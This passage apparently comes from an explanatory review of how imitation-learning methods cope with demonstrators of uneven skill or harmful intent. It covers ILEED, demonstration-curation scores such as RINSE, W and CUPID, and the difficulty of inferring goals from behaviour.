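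In the most lopsided group, one demonstrator followed the trained policy 99% of the time and the other nine followed it 1% of the time. In a maze with obstacles, cloning scored 0.18 and ILEED scored 0.91, close to the trained policy's 0.95. A learner can pick out one expert among nine novices because the novices' random actions do not form a consistent pattern that competes with the expert's. But with the same group in the locked-door maze, ILEED scored only 0.57, while GAIL scored 0.96.

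These demonstrators made exactly the kind of errors that ILEED assumes, so the test was as favourable to ILEED as possible. Some of its lead over cloning must also come from cloning going wrong in a way unrelated to unskilled demonstrators. When all ten demonstrators in the obstacle maze followed the trained policy 99% of the time, cloning scored 0.63 and ILEED scored 0.94. A faithful copy of those demonstrators should have scored about 0.95, since the trained policy still scores 0.94 with ten times as much randomness.

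The robot data came from Robomimic's six human operators, who used a simulated arm to place a square nut on a rod. Beliaev and colleagues compared ILEED with the Robomimic study's published results, the best of which came from cloning with a network that remembers recent steps. ILEED raised the average success rate over seven combinations of operators from 61.6% to 66.4%. It gained the most on data from operators with similar labels, for example from 66.0% to 72.7% for the Better pair alone. With all six operators, both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time. If the gain came from telling skilled people from unskilled ones, one would expect it to be larger for groups with mixed labels. However, each ILEED figure is an average of only three training runs.

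Beliaev and colleagues took chess endgames with only kings and pawns from an online archive of about 10 million games, and sorted the players into five groups by rating. ILEED was given each move's group, but not which groups were stronger. It estimated expertise levels of 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329 for the groups. These are in the right order, though the top two are almost equal. Ranking groups is easier than ranking individual players, since each group pools the moves of many people with similar ratings. The resulting policy still played poorly, losing the equivalent of 3.27 pawns per move, compared with 4.00 for cloning and 12.30 for random moves.

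All these results come from a version of ILEED that gives each person the same expertise level in every situation. Letting the level vary by situation did not improve performance in those experiments. It did in a fourth experiment, which had three grid worlds in a row and three simulated demonstrators, each skilled in one world and almost entirely random in the other two. With varying levels, ILEED scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for cloning. ILEED scored 0.19 with one level per person, and 0.10 without the demonstrators' identities. When all three demonstrators were fully skilled in every world, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below their 0.94. The evidence that a learner can combine different people's strengths is strong in one simulation but does not yet extend to human demonstrators.

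### Errors that are not random

The lowest expertise level means acting at random, so ILEED cannot represent a demonstrator who is consistently wrong. If a driver always turns right where left is correct, ILEED can at best set that driver's expertise to 0 and ignore the records. It cannot use them as evidence for turning left, whereas Dawid and Skene's error tables could. With two options, representing a demonstrator who always chooses the wrong one would need an expertise level of −1.

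ILEED does worse if the right-turner supplies 70% of the records. The data are then most probable if the right-turner has expertise 1 and the left-turner has expertise 0, so the policy always turns right. A group of novices who share a bad habit could produce the same result.

Real lack of skill may not look like randomness either. On the Robomimic task that ILEED used, *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* finds that the Worse operators were mostly slow. With a limit of 25 seconds per attempt, a policy needs 1.55 times as many demonstrations from Worse operators as from Better operators to reach the same success rate, but only 1.11 times as many with a limit of 100 seconds. Adding randomness to a fast operator's movements is a poor way to describe someone who makes the right movements slowly. Slowness explains less of the difference when the robot has to move a can between bins, where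 a longer time limit reduced the multiple only from 1.88 to 1.61.

The same paper finds that mixing demonstrators can itself hurt learning. A dataset that was half Better and half Worse needed 13% more demonstrations than the two groups' separate values predicted. Even combining the two Better operators produced a less successful policy, on average, than using the same number of demonstrations from either one alone. People therefore differ partly in style, and a learner that treats every departure from the common pattern as a lack of skill may penalise someone who is simply different.

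Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, start from the opposite assumption, that everyone is good at the task but has a different strategy. Their method belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner works out what people are trying to achieve from what they do. It gives each strategy i its own reward function,

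$$R_i=R_0+\alpha_i\tilde R_i,$$

where R_0 is the goal that everyone shares, R̃_i is the preference specific to that strategy, and α_i is the strength of that preference. Two table-tennis players may both want to win the point, for instance, while one attacks and the other waits for a mistake. Chen and colleagues tested the method in two simulations and on a real table-tennis robot. It handles differences that ILEED would mistake for poor skill, but it has no place for a demonstrator who is actually bad. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) brings expertise estimation into this branch of the field.

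### Learning by guessing who did it

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume that demonstrators share one way of doing the task badly, rather than making random errors. In their model, every demonstrator's records mix the same good behaviour with the same poor behaviour, and people differ only in the proportions.

A learner can use demonstrators' identities to estimate the quality of their records. Suppose Dana and Eli supply equally many records, and 80% of Dana's are good but only 20% of Eli's are. A clearly good record is four times as likely to be Dana's as Eli's, and a clearly bad one is four times as likely to be Eli's. A classifier trained to predict who produced each record therefore also measures its quality. A predicted probability of 80% that a record is Dana's means it is good, 20% means it is bad, and values in between convert to intermediate scores.

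The proportions are unknown at first, so the learner starts with an estimate, scores all the records, updates each person's proportion to the share of their records that score above one half, and repeats. Dawid and Skene's method alternates in the same way, and both methods can divide the records correctly but mistake the bad ones for the good ones. Pan and colleagues solve this by asking an expert about five records and reversing all the scores if they contradict most of the answers. Asking about a single record worked about as well. The robot then practises in the environment with the scores as its reward, while the method keeps refining them.

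Pan and colleagues tested this on four simulated robot bodies, using six simulated demonstrators who each supplied 5,000 records. When between 10% and 90% of each demonstrator's records were good, the scores classified at least 99.9% of the records correctly. On a four-legged robot, the final policy earned a reward of about 6,085, compared with 1,428 for ILEED and 1,342 for cloning. ILEED did better than cloning in five of the eight tests and worse in the other three.

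The comparison is not quite fair to ILEED, which learns only from recorded data and cannot practise. Pan and colleagues also set one parameter to match the true share of good records, which a developer would not normally know. Their data fit their assumptions about error, just as the grid worlds fitted ILEED's. Still, the results show that ILEED can lose most of its advantage when poor behaviour follows a pattern.

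The classifier needs people to differ in quality and in little else. When only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's records were good, between 21% and 57% of the records that the method first labelled good were bad, although practice corrected most of these errors. If Dana is left-handed and Eli isn't, a classifier could tell them apart by which hand they use and treat handedness as a sign of quality. Pan and colleagues' simulated demonstrators had no such quirks, so it is unclear how well the method would work on Robomimic's slow and fast operators.

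### Telling the policy whose behaviour to copy

A simpler method uses demonstrators' identities without estimating their skill. During training, the developer tells the policy who gave each demonstration, and later asks it to act like a particular person. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a two-armed robot that folds T-shirts. It adds an operator's identifier to the policy's written instruction, and compares the result with cloning everyone and with cloning only one proficient operator. Each row of the table reports ten attempts.

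| Training data | Operator named when the robot acts | Shirts finished | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient operator only | None | 2 | 3.3 |
| All operators, without identifiers | None | 4 | 3.8 |
| All operators, with identifiers | Proficient operator | 8 | 4.6 |
| All operators, with identifiers | None | 6 | 4.4 |
| All operators, with identifiers | Slower, less proficient operator | 5 | 4.0 |

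The robot did worse when trained only on one operator's data, even though that operator was good and had supplied 19.5 hours of folding. It did best when trained on everyone's data with that operator identified. A plausible reason is that even clumsy folders provide useful examples of how cloth moves, and the identifier lets the policy use these examples without copying the clumsiness.

Ten attempts is a small sample, however. If naming the proficient operator made no difference compared with ordinary cloning, a lead of eight to four or more would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The lead of eight to two over the filtered data is less likely to be luck, since chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about one time in ninety.

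Someone still has to choose which operator to name, and Allshire and colleagues already knew who folded well. With hundreds of unknown operators, a method like ILEED could suggest candidates, and a few test runs could check them. The identifier carries over an operator's habits as well as their skill. When the robot imitated the proficient operator, it often flattened a half-folded shirt and started again, which Allshire and colleagues attribute to that operator's stricter standards.

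A person's skill also changes with practice. For these experiments, Allshire and colleagues kept only the later half of each operator's recordings, because operators tend to fold better as they gain experience. ILEED assumes that each demonstrator follows one fixed policy, so it would give a person the same skill vector on their first day and their hundredth, even if they had improved.

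## Should the learner judge each demonstration rather than each person?

An estimate of a person's skill, such as the one ILEED produces, cannot separate that person's good demonstrations from their bad ones. In one Robomimic dataset, a single experienced teleoperator recorded 200 demonstrations of a robot assembling a small frame and hanging a wrench on it. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) ranked these demonstrations by how smoothly the arm moved. A policy trained on the smoother half succeeded 71% of the time, compared with at most 61% for the rougher half and 63% for all 200.

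Roboticists have therefore turned to demonstration curation, which means scoring recorded demonstrations, whoever supplied them, and dropping the worst before training.

### How much the operator matters

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Robomimic datasets and measured how much operators' skill affects a policy. Six operators each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. The table gives success rates for placing a square nut on a rod, using ordinary behavioural cloning and cloning with a network that remembers recent steps.

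| Training data | Ordinary cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Worse pair (100 demonstrations) | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Okay pair (100) | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Better pair (100) | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Better and Worse pairs together (200) | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| One experienced operator (200) | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Ordinary cloning succeeded nearly 37 percentage points more often when trained on 100 demonstrations from the Better pair than on 100 from the Worse pair. On an easier task, moving a can between bins, the gap was about 27 points for ordinary cloning but only 7 for the network with memory.

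Adding the Worse pair's data to the Better pair's lowered the success rate of ordinary cloning by 12 points but raised that of the network with memory by about 7. The skill labels were accurate in both cases, so knowing who is skilled isn't enough to decide which data to remove.

### Smoothness and frequency

The scores that are easiest to compute are based only on how the robot moved. Research on human movement has found that skilled movements tend to be smooth, while tremor and hesitation cause rapid changes in speed. Kulkarni and colleagues use this finding in RINSE, a system with two scores.

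One of them, spectral arc length, comes from rehabilitation medicine. It breaks the arm's speed over time down into frequencies. Slow changes in speed appear at low frequencies and tremor at high ones. If L_k is the logarithm of the strength at frequency f_k, the score is

$$\text{SAL}=-\sum_{k}\sqrt{(f_k-f_{k-1})^2+(L_k-L_{k-1})^2}.$$

The sum is the length of the line connecting the values on a graph. The minus sign makes every score negative, and a score closer to zero means smoother movement. Suppose the values of L at four frequencies, one unit apart, are 5, 3, 2 and 1. The line is about 5.1 units long, so the score is −5.1. If a tremor raises the third value from 2 to 6, the line rises and falls again, and the score drops to −10.5.

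RINSE's other score, trajectory-envelope distance, measures the average distance between the arm's path and a simple smooth curve fitted to it. It treats the moments around gripping and releasing an object separately, because even an expert's movements change abruptly then.

Kulkarni and colleagues explain why removing rough demonstrations can help a policy that minimises squared error. The policy's average error consists of its distance from the demonstrators' average action and the variation among the demonstrators' actions in the same situation. Filtering can reduce this variation, which no policy can do. But it also leaves fewer examples for learning the average action, so it helps only if the variation falls enough to make up for the lost data. The argument does not address whether the remaining actions are correct, since they can be consistent but wrong.

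RINSE's results depend a lot on the task. The table shows the better of its two scores in each case.

| Task | Demonstrations kept | Success after filtering | Success with all the data | Success with random subsets of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms pass a hammer (simulated) | 50 of 300 | 55% | 39% | Not reported |
| Place a square nut on a rod (simulated) | 50 of 300 | 75% | 76% | Not reported |
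| Push a block (real robot) | 100 of 200 | 88% | 68% | 59% |
| Pick and place (real robot) | 40 of 80 | 76% | 76% | 55% |

The paper's headline figure of 16% higher success is for the hammer task, where success was 16 percentage points higher than with training on all 300 demonstrations, a relative improvement of about 41%. On the block task, the gain over using all the data was 20 points, or 22 successes in 25 attempts compared with 17. Chance alone would produce a lead that large about one time in twelve, but both of RINSE's scores also beat random subsets of 50, 100 and 150 demonstrations, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

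In the pick-and-place result, filtering did much better than random selection but had no advantage over using all 80 demonstrations. That gain matters to a developer who can store or train on only 40 demonstrations, but one who already has all 80 and can use them has no reason to filter.

Smoothness also depends on equipment. In a separate set of recordings, operators who guided the arm by hand produced the smoothest demonstrations, followed by those who used virtual-reality controllers and then a spacemouse, a desktop knob that moves in three dimensions. The success rates of policies trained on these recordings followed the same order, so the scores were useful. But in a dataset that mixes equipment, a filter could discard a skilled person's work mainly because they had the worst controller.

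*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* ranks demonstrations by frequency content in a simpler way. It takes the arm's position along each of three axes d, calculates the strength X_d(Ω) of each frequency Ω, and adds up the squares:

$$W=\sum_{d=1}^{3}\sum_{\Omega}|X_d(\Omega)|^2.$$

The developer keeps the demonstrations with the lowest W. The paper presents W as a measure of jitter, but the sum includes all frequencies, low and high. By Parseval's theorem, a standard result about such transforms, this total equals

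$$W=T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x(t)\rVert^2,$$

where x(t) is the arm's position at moment t and T is the number of recorded moments. Suppose someone shuffled the moments of a recording into random order. The arm would appear to jump about wildly, but W would not change at all. W is high when a recording is long or when the arm is far from the point that the coordinates are measured from.

The ranking still worked well. Across eight combinations of dataset, task and type of input, keeping the better half of the demonstrations raised average success from 58% to 74%. Choosing them by the known quality labels gave 72%. The largest gain came on the can task with demonstrations from 15 non-experts, where success rose from 31% to 86%. In the two Robomimic tests with camera images, filtering changed success by only two points, up in one and down in the other.

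Unless the code differs from the formula, the most likely explanation is that W mostly removes long demonstrations. Novices take longer because they hesitate and retry, so duration is a reasonable sign of skill. But filtering by duration would also penalise people who are slow because they are careful. The paper compares W with path length and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), but not with duration, which would have been the most informative comparison.

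The method also helped in a more realistic setting. Five older adults at a retirement facility taught a robot to open a microwave, giving 15 to 20 demonstrations each. The researchers used each person's data to adapt a general-purpose robot policy. Keeping only 60% of the demonstrations raised average success from 15% to 38%. Success improved for every participant, though for two of them the gain was only five percentage points, or one extra success in 20 attempts.

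### Scores learned from labelled examples

Instead of deciding in advance what good movement looks like, a developer can label some demonstrations and train a network to recognise quality. Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discern*, did this with three labels: good, okay and bad. Their method works as follows:

1. Cut each demonstration into short segments, and note how far through the demonstration each one comes. The same movement may be sensible near the start and a sign of trouble near the end.
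2. Train a network to represent each segment as a short list of numbers, so that segments of similar quality get similar lists.
3. Train a second network, the critic, to give segments from better demonstrations higher scores than segments from worse ones.
4. Score the segments of an unlabelled demonstration, and rank it by the share of segments that look good.

Kuhar and colleagues tested this on Robomimic's square-nut task, with labels for 150 demonstrations and another 150 to choose from. When the same six operators supplied both sets, 43 of the 50 demonstrations that the method selected were good. A policy trained on the selected demonstrations and the 50 best labelled ones succeeded 66% of the time, as often as one trained on a perfect selection. ILEED, which does not use the labels, reached 54%, and random selection 44%.

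They also trained the critic on three operators and used it to judge demonstrations from the other three. This time 39 of the 50 selected demonstrations were good. The policy succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 46% for a perfect selection and 20% for a random one. So the critic had learned something about quality that applies to people it wasn't trained on.

However, Robomimic's labels are assigned to operators, not individual runs, so every demonstration by a Better operator counts as good, even if it went badly. Kuhar and colleagues point out that one person's runs can differ drastically. But these tests could not show whether their method identifies a skilled person's bad run, because a method could score perfectly just by recognising which group each operator belonged to.

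The method also drops whole demonstrations, though Kuhar and colleagues acknowledge that a poor one may contain useful parts. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) found in *Quality over Quantity* that choosing individual moments instead selected too many of grasping and too few of reaching, leaving the robot little data on how to get to the object. Policies trained on whole demonstrations succeeded more often.

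### Estimating what each demonstration does to the policy

Developers ultimately want to know how the robot's success rate would change if they removed a demonstration. They could remove each one in turn and train again, but with 300 demonstrations that would take 300 training runs. An influence function estimates the answer from a single trained policy. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, define the influence of a demonstration ξ as

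$$\Psi(\xi)=-\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\xi;\pi_\theta).$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- θ stands for the policy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- ℓ(ξ; π_θ) is the policy's average loss on the actions in this demonstration. Its gradient, ∇_θ ℓ, gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter.
- H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the whole dataset. It measures how strongly the data as a whole hold the parameters in place, and multiplying by its inverse turns one demonstration's pull into an actual shift.
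- J(π_θ) is the policy's expected return, which counts a success as 1 and a failure as −1. Its gradient, ∇_θ J, gives the rate at which expected return changes with each parameter.

The minus sign appears because training moves parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. A positive influence means giving the demonstration more weight would make the robot succeed more often. Removing the demonstration from a dataset of n demonstrations changes expected return by approximately −Ψ(ξ)/n.

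Take a policy with a single parameter θ, which is how many centimetres to the right of a hole the robot releases a peg. There are ten demonstrations, and the loss on each is half the squared distance between θ and the demonstrated position. Training sets θ to the average, say 0.2. One demonstrator released the peg at 1.2, so the gradient of the loss on that demonstration is 0.2 − 1.2 = −1. H is 1. Suppose each extra centimetre lowers the success rate by 25 percentage points, which lowers expected return by 0.5. The influence is then

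$$\Psi=-(-0.5)\times 1\times(-1)=-0.5.$$

The formula predicts that removing this demonstration will raise expected return by 0.5/10 = 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points of success. Retraining on the other nine would move θ to about 0.089 and raise success by 2.8 points. The estimate is slightly low because the formula treats the removal as a very small change.

On a real robot, nobody has a formula for how success depends on the parameters. Agia and colleagues therefore let the trained policy attempt the task and record whether each attempt τ succeeds. They show that the influence equals

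$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right],$$

where R(τ) is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, T is the number of steps, and ψ estimates how much extra weight on the demonstrated action a would raise the log-probability of the robot's action a′. A demonstration gains credit for encouraging what the robot did in successful attempts and loses credit for encouraging what it did in failures. CUPID used 100 attempts per task in simulation and 25 on real robots.

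In one test on a real robot, every demonstration showed the robot successfully tucking a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up first. Before testing, Agia and colleagues shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on all the data always slid the bin and failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations and removed many of them, and the new policy succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

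In another test, a robot had to pull a book off a shelf in one of two ways, depending on whether a second book lay on top of it. Most demonstrations of one method happened to have white backgrounds, so the policy used the background as a cue. CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84% by removing demonstrations that reinforced this coincidence. The removed demonstrations weren't clumsy, and most would have been harmless in a more balanced dataset. A demonstration's value therefore depends partly on the rest of the data, which a score based only on movement can't take into account.

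CUPID captures this only partly. To choose a group of demonstrations to remove, it adds up their separate influences. If two demonstrations teach the same essential movement, either may look dispensable, but removing both would hurt the robot's performance. On the square-nut task, removing almost any demonstration lowered success.

Lee and colleagues' method, Quality over Quantity, replaces success with a more convenient target, a small validation set of usually ten demonstrations of the desired behaviour. For each recorded action in the training data, it compares the gradient with that of every validation action and keeps the highest similarity. If two gradients point the same way, training on one action also makes the other more likely. A demonstration's score is the average of these similarities over its actions. The method leaves out H, which takes a great deal of computation for a large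 network.

The simulated test used a Robomimic dataset in which one operator moved a can to the correct bin 100 times and deliberately tossed it outside the bin 100 times. After filtering, 99.4% of the remaining actions came from successful demonstrations. The policy succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method, which selects data by similarity of visual motion. When a real robot had to grasp a banana, the policy succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a method that selects similar situations and actions.

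The reported gains of 23.2% and 30.0% are therefore percentage-point gains over the best rival selection method, not over training on all the data. Lee and colleagues also kept exactly as many demonstrations as there were successful ones, a number a developer might not know. They did not compare their method with CUPID.

*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* tested CUPID and found that it performed poorly. After CUPID removed half the data, average success was 53%, lower than with no filtering. The result on the square-nut task is consistent with what Agia and colleagues found. But success also fell from 31% to 21% on the non-experts' can demonstrations, where other filters helped a great deal. Since each team reports that its own method performs best, an independent comparison would be more convincing than either result.

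CUPID is also much slower than W, taking about six hours to rank the demonstrations for one task, compared with ten seconds for W. Agia and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by curating data with a small policy and then training a larger one on that data. In their tests, data that CUPID had selected for small policies also improved a general-purpose robot model, which suggests that large-scale pretraining does not teach a model to ignore bad demonstrations.

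### What motion scores miss

*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven simple scores in a simulated task where a robot arm carries an object to a goal. Bedi generated clean demonstrations with a script that nearly always succeeds, then damaged 40% of them. In one experiment the damage was subtle, such as tremor or a recording that stops early. In the other it was structural, with the gripper opening on the way so that the arm dropped the object.

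Bedi measured how often each score ranked a clean demonstration above a damaged one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the damage was a dropped object, spectral arc length, which RINSE also uses, was right only 24% of the time, because the demonstration that dropped the object usually looked smoother. None of the scores based on actions alone did much better than guessing. The best score, at 86%, compares the states the robot passes through with those in the most similar demonstrations.

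A policy trained on the contaminated data succeeded 36.0% of the time, compared with 62.7% for one trained only on clean data. Selecting demonstrations by smoothness lowered success to 27.3%, although variation between training runs could explain a difference of that size. Selecting them by the best score raised success to 48.0%, but another score that was right 76% of the time reached only 37.3%. Removing more bad demonstrations than good ones is evidently not enough, perhaps because it also matters which good ones are removed.

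These numbers call for some caution. Each is an average of only three runs in a very simple simulator. In the experiment with subtle damage, smoothness was no better than guessing at identifying damaged demonstrations, yet selecting by smoothness raised success from 55.3% to 70.0%. An almost random filter shouldn't do that, so luck probably played a part. Bedi also says the dropped objects were designed partly so that scores based on actions would miss them.

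Supporters of motion scores have a good answer to Bedi's audit, which tested smoothness without first checking where the object ended up. Kulkarni and colleagues say that RINSE assumes someone has already removed failed demonstrations, and they describe smoothness as "necessary but not sufficient for quality". Dropping the object would normally count as a failure, so a check on its final position should remove these demonstrations before anyone measures smoothness.

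W's developers cannot give the same answer, because they deliberately ignore whether a demonstration succeeded. They argue that failed attempts can still teach a robot how to recover from mistakes. They concede that a failed attempt with smooth movements could go undetected, but say that most of the harm in real novices' data comes from erratic trial and error. Their results with non-experts support this, though only for honest people who are still learning to control a robot.

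Checking for success does not help with the recycling bin, because every demonstration there succeeded. Agia and colleagues tried two general quality scores on those demonstrations, including one that favours varied demonstrations with predictable actions. Both scores rated picking up the bin lower because those movements varied more, and the resulting policies went back to sliding it. Agia and colleagues warn that intuitive measures of quality sometimes do worse than choosing demonstrations at random. They didn't test RINSE, but a smoothness score could easily favour sliding too, since it takes one simple movement.

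A motion score is therefore a sensible first filter for novices' data once someone has removed the failed demonstrations. It is a poor guide when skilled people use different strategies, so a developer then needs to test what the robot does after training.

### Skilled demonstrations of harmful acts

None of these scores measures what a demonstrator intended. Suppose a household robot is learning to clear a kitchen table, and one operator puts the bleach in the fridge next to the juice. The movement is smooth and quick, so it passes both RINSE and W. A critic trained on labels for operators' skill would probably rate it highly too. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* explicitly excludes demonstrations meant to fool the learner and covers only honest mistakes.

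With CUPID, a demonstration's credit depends on R, the measure of success. A robot that copies the operator succeeds if R only requires an empty table, so the demonstration gains credit. But if R also requires the bleach to be in a locked cupboard, the same behaviour fails and the demonstration loses credit. The test attempts also have to include bleach, because CUPID provides no information about situations that don't come up in them.

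Quality over Quantity has a similar weakness. If no validation demonstration shows what to do with bleach, the closest match to a demonstration that puts bleach in the fridge may be one that puts juice there, and the harmful demonstration would score highly. In both methods, somebody has to think of the harm before the score can reflect it. A developer who hadn't thought of it might still become suspicious if every demonstration with bleach in the fridge came from the same person, but could notice this only if the dataset recorded who gave each demonstration.

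## Can a learner tell lack of skill from harmful intent?

The operator who put the bleach in the fridge may have wanted to hurt someone or may have mistaken the bottle for juice, and the recording could look the same either way. A developer would want to respond differently in each case, because better training might fix the mistake, whereas malice would cast doubt on everything else the operator recorded.

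A simpler example makes the problem clearer. A worker drives a cart towards a shelf. Steering left leads into the shelf, steering right leads past it, and the worker always steers left. At least three explanations fit:

| What the worker wants | How the worker chooses actions |
|---|---|
| To hit the shelf | Always takes the best action for the goal |
| To miss the shelf | Always takes the worst action for the goal |
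| Anything at all | Always steers left, whatever the goal |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner can't tell such explanations apart by observation alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The learner sees only the policy π, and a pair (p, R) fits it whenever p(R) = π.

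Every reward function fits, because some planner ignores its input and always produces π. The opposite goal also always fits. If −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R, then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Someone who always does the opposite of what they want will also do so near other shelves.

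This ignorance can lead to bad choices. Suppose a robot takes over the cart, and the outcome the worker wants is worth 1 while the other is worth −1. If the robot always steers one way, it may lose 2 points compared with the right choice, while steering at random loses 1 point on average whatever the worker wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, for every policy there is some reward function that makes the loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

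### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a short extra instruction, so an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

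Some absurd explanations of a worker's behavior are simpler than the realistic one. Two examples are that the worker wants nothing and just acts, and that the worker wants exactly what happens at every moment and never makes a mistake. A few lines of code can construct either from the worker's policy. A realistic explanation has to describe the person's actual biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the realistic explanation more complex, but they state it only as a conjecture.

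The length of a program also depends on the programming language. They concede that somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol, but the designer would have to know that explanation first.

Two explanations that are "about equally simple" can still differ enough for a learner to prefer one. If each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. In the cart example, this preference would probably favour the wrong explanation. In an ordinary programming language, "take the best action" is shorter than "find the best action and do the reverse", so a learner that prefers simplicity would lean towards believing that the worker wants to crash, even if somebody had connected the steering backwards.

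### Assumptions that break the tie

People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, which the paper calls normative assumptions. A learner needs some normative assumptions too.

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people are roughly competent. If a learner assumes that a well-meaning worker hits the shelf 12% of the time by accident and a hostile one hits it 88% of the time, then ten collisions in ten runs are about 450 million times as likely from the hostile worker. Even if the learner started with odds of a million to one in favour of good intentions, it would end up with odds of about 450 to 1 against them. It would draw the same conclusion about a well-meaning worker whose steering was reversed, because its model doesn't include people who make the same mistake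 every time.

A learner can instead assume that every demonstrator means well. ILEED does this in effect, since the worst demonstrator it can model acts at random. For the cart, this assumption gives the right behaviour even if the worker is hostile, but only because the developer already knows that carts should avoid shelves. On a task where the developer doesn't know what good behaviour looks like, the learner would treat a hostile worker's data as honest evidence of good behaviour.

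Knowing how someone reached a decision could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, its code might show whether the decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner, as long as the variable named "cards" really represented cards. Nobody can read a human worker's reasoning this way. We could watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting that evidence already requires many assumptions about people.

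Another possible assumption is that people get better at what they are trying to do. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, use it to infer a person's goals from how their behaviour changes with practice. If θ_t stands for the parameters of the person's policy at stage t, they assume that

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha_t\nabla_\theta J(\theta_t,\omega).$$

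Here ω is a list of weights for how much the person likes or dislikes each feature of the outcome, such as collisions. J is the person's expected total reward, its gradient points in the direction that increases J fastest, and α_t is the step size. The method fits the weights and step sizes to the observed changes. If the worker's collision rate falls from 100% to 20% over a week, the weight on collisions comes out negative, so the worker was trying to avoid them.

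Armstrong and Mindermann's problem reappears in this formula, because reversing the signs of ω and every α_t leaves the predicted changes the same. Ramponi and colleagues exclude that solution by requiring every α_t to be positive, which in effect assumes that people move towards their goals. They tested the method only in simulations. It cannot infer the worker's goals if the worker's driving never changes, and a patient saboteur could fake an improvement.

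### Inferring what the driver believes about the controls

A worker with reversed steering may act sensibly given a false belief about what the steering does. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, try to infer such beliefs. They assume that a person is more likely to choose an action a in situation s the better it looks to them:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},\qquad Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

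Q is how good the action looks, R is the immediate reward, V is the value of continuing from the next situation s′, and γ sets how much the future counts. T gives the probability of each next situation. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning uses the real probabilities for T and infers R. Reddy and colleagues first use tasks where R is known and look for the beliefs T that make the person's actions most probable.

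A developer could ask the worker to park the cart in several marked bays. If the worker steers left whenever the bay is on the right, the learner infers that the worker believes steering left moves the cart right. When the worker later steers into the shelf, the learner concludes that they were trying to pass it. The worker has to attempt several bays because any behaviour on a single task could be explained by supposing the worker believes every action leads straight to the bay.

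Reddy and colleagues tested almost this situation in a simulated seven-by-seven grid. The simulated user had scrambled buttons, so that "left" might move them down. A standard method that assumed the user understood the buttons failed to learn the user's goals. The same method recovered the goals accurately when it used a model of the user's beliefs about the buttons, learned from tasks whose goals were known. A learner that inferred goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the method with the learned model. Reddy and colleagues connect this weaker performance with Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

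In another study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game about using thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. There were nine possible landing sites, and the goal was always known. The players' inferred beliefs matched a slower version of the game, in which their actions would have made more sense. The software then helped by replacing each action with the one whose real effect was closest to what the player seemed to expect.

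Each participant played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in varying order. With assistance they landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which may help players whatever they believe about the game. The study had no third condition that only slowed the spacecraft, so it is weaker evidence that the inferred beliefs were the players' real ones. It also tested assistance rather than the inference of unknown goals, which was shown to work only in simulation.

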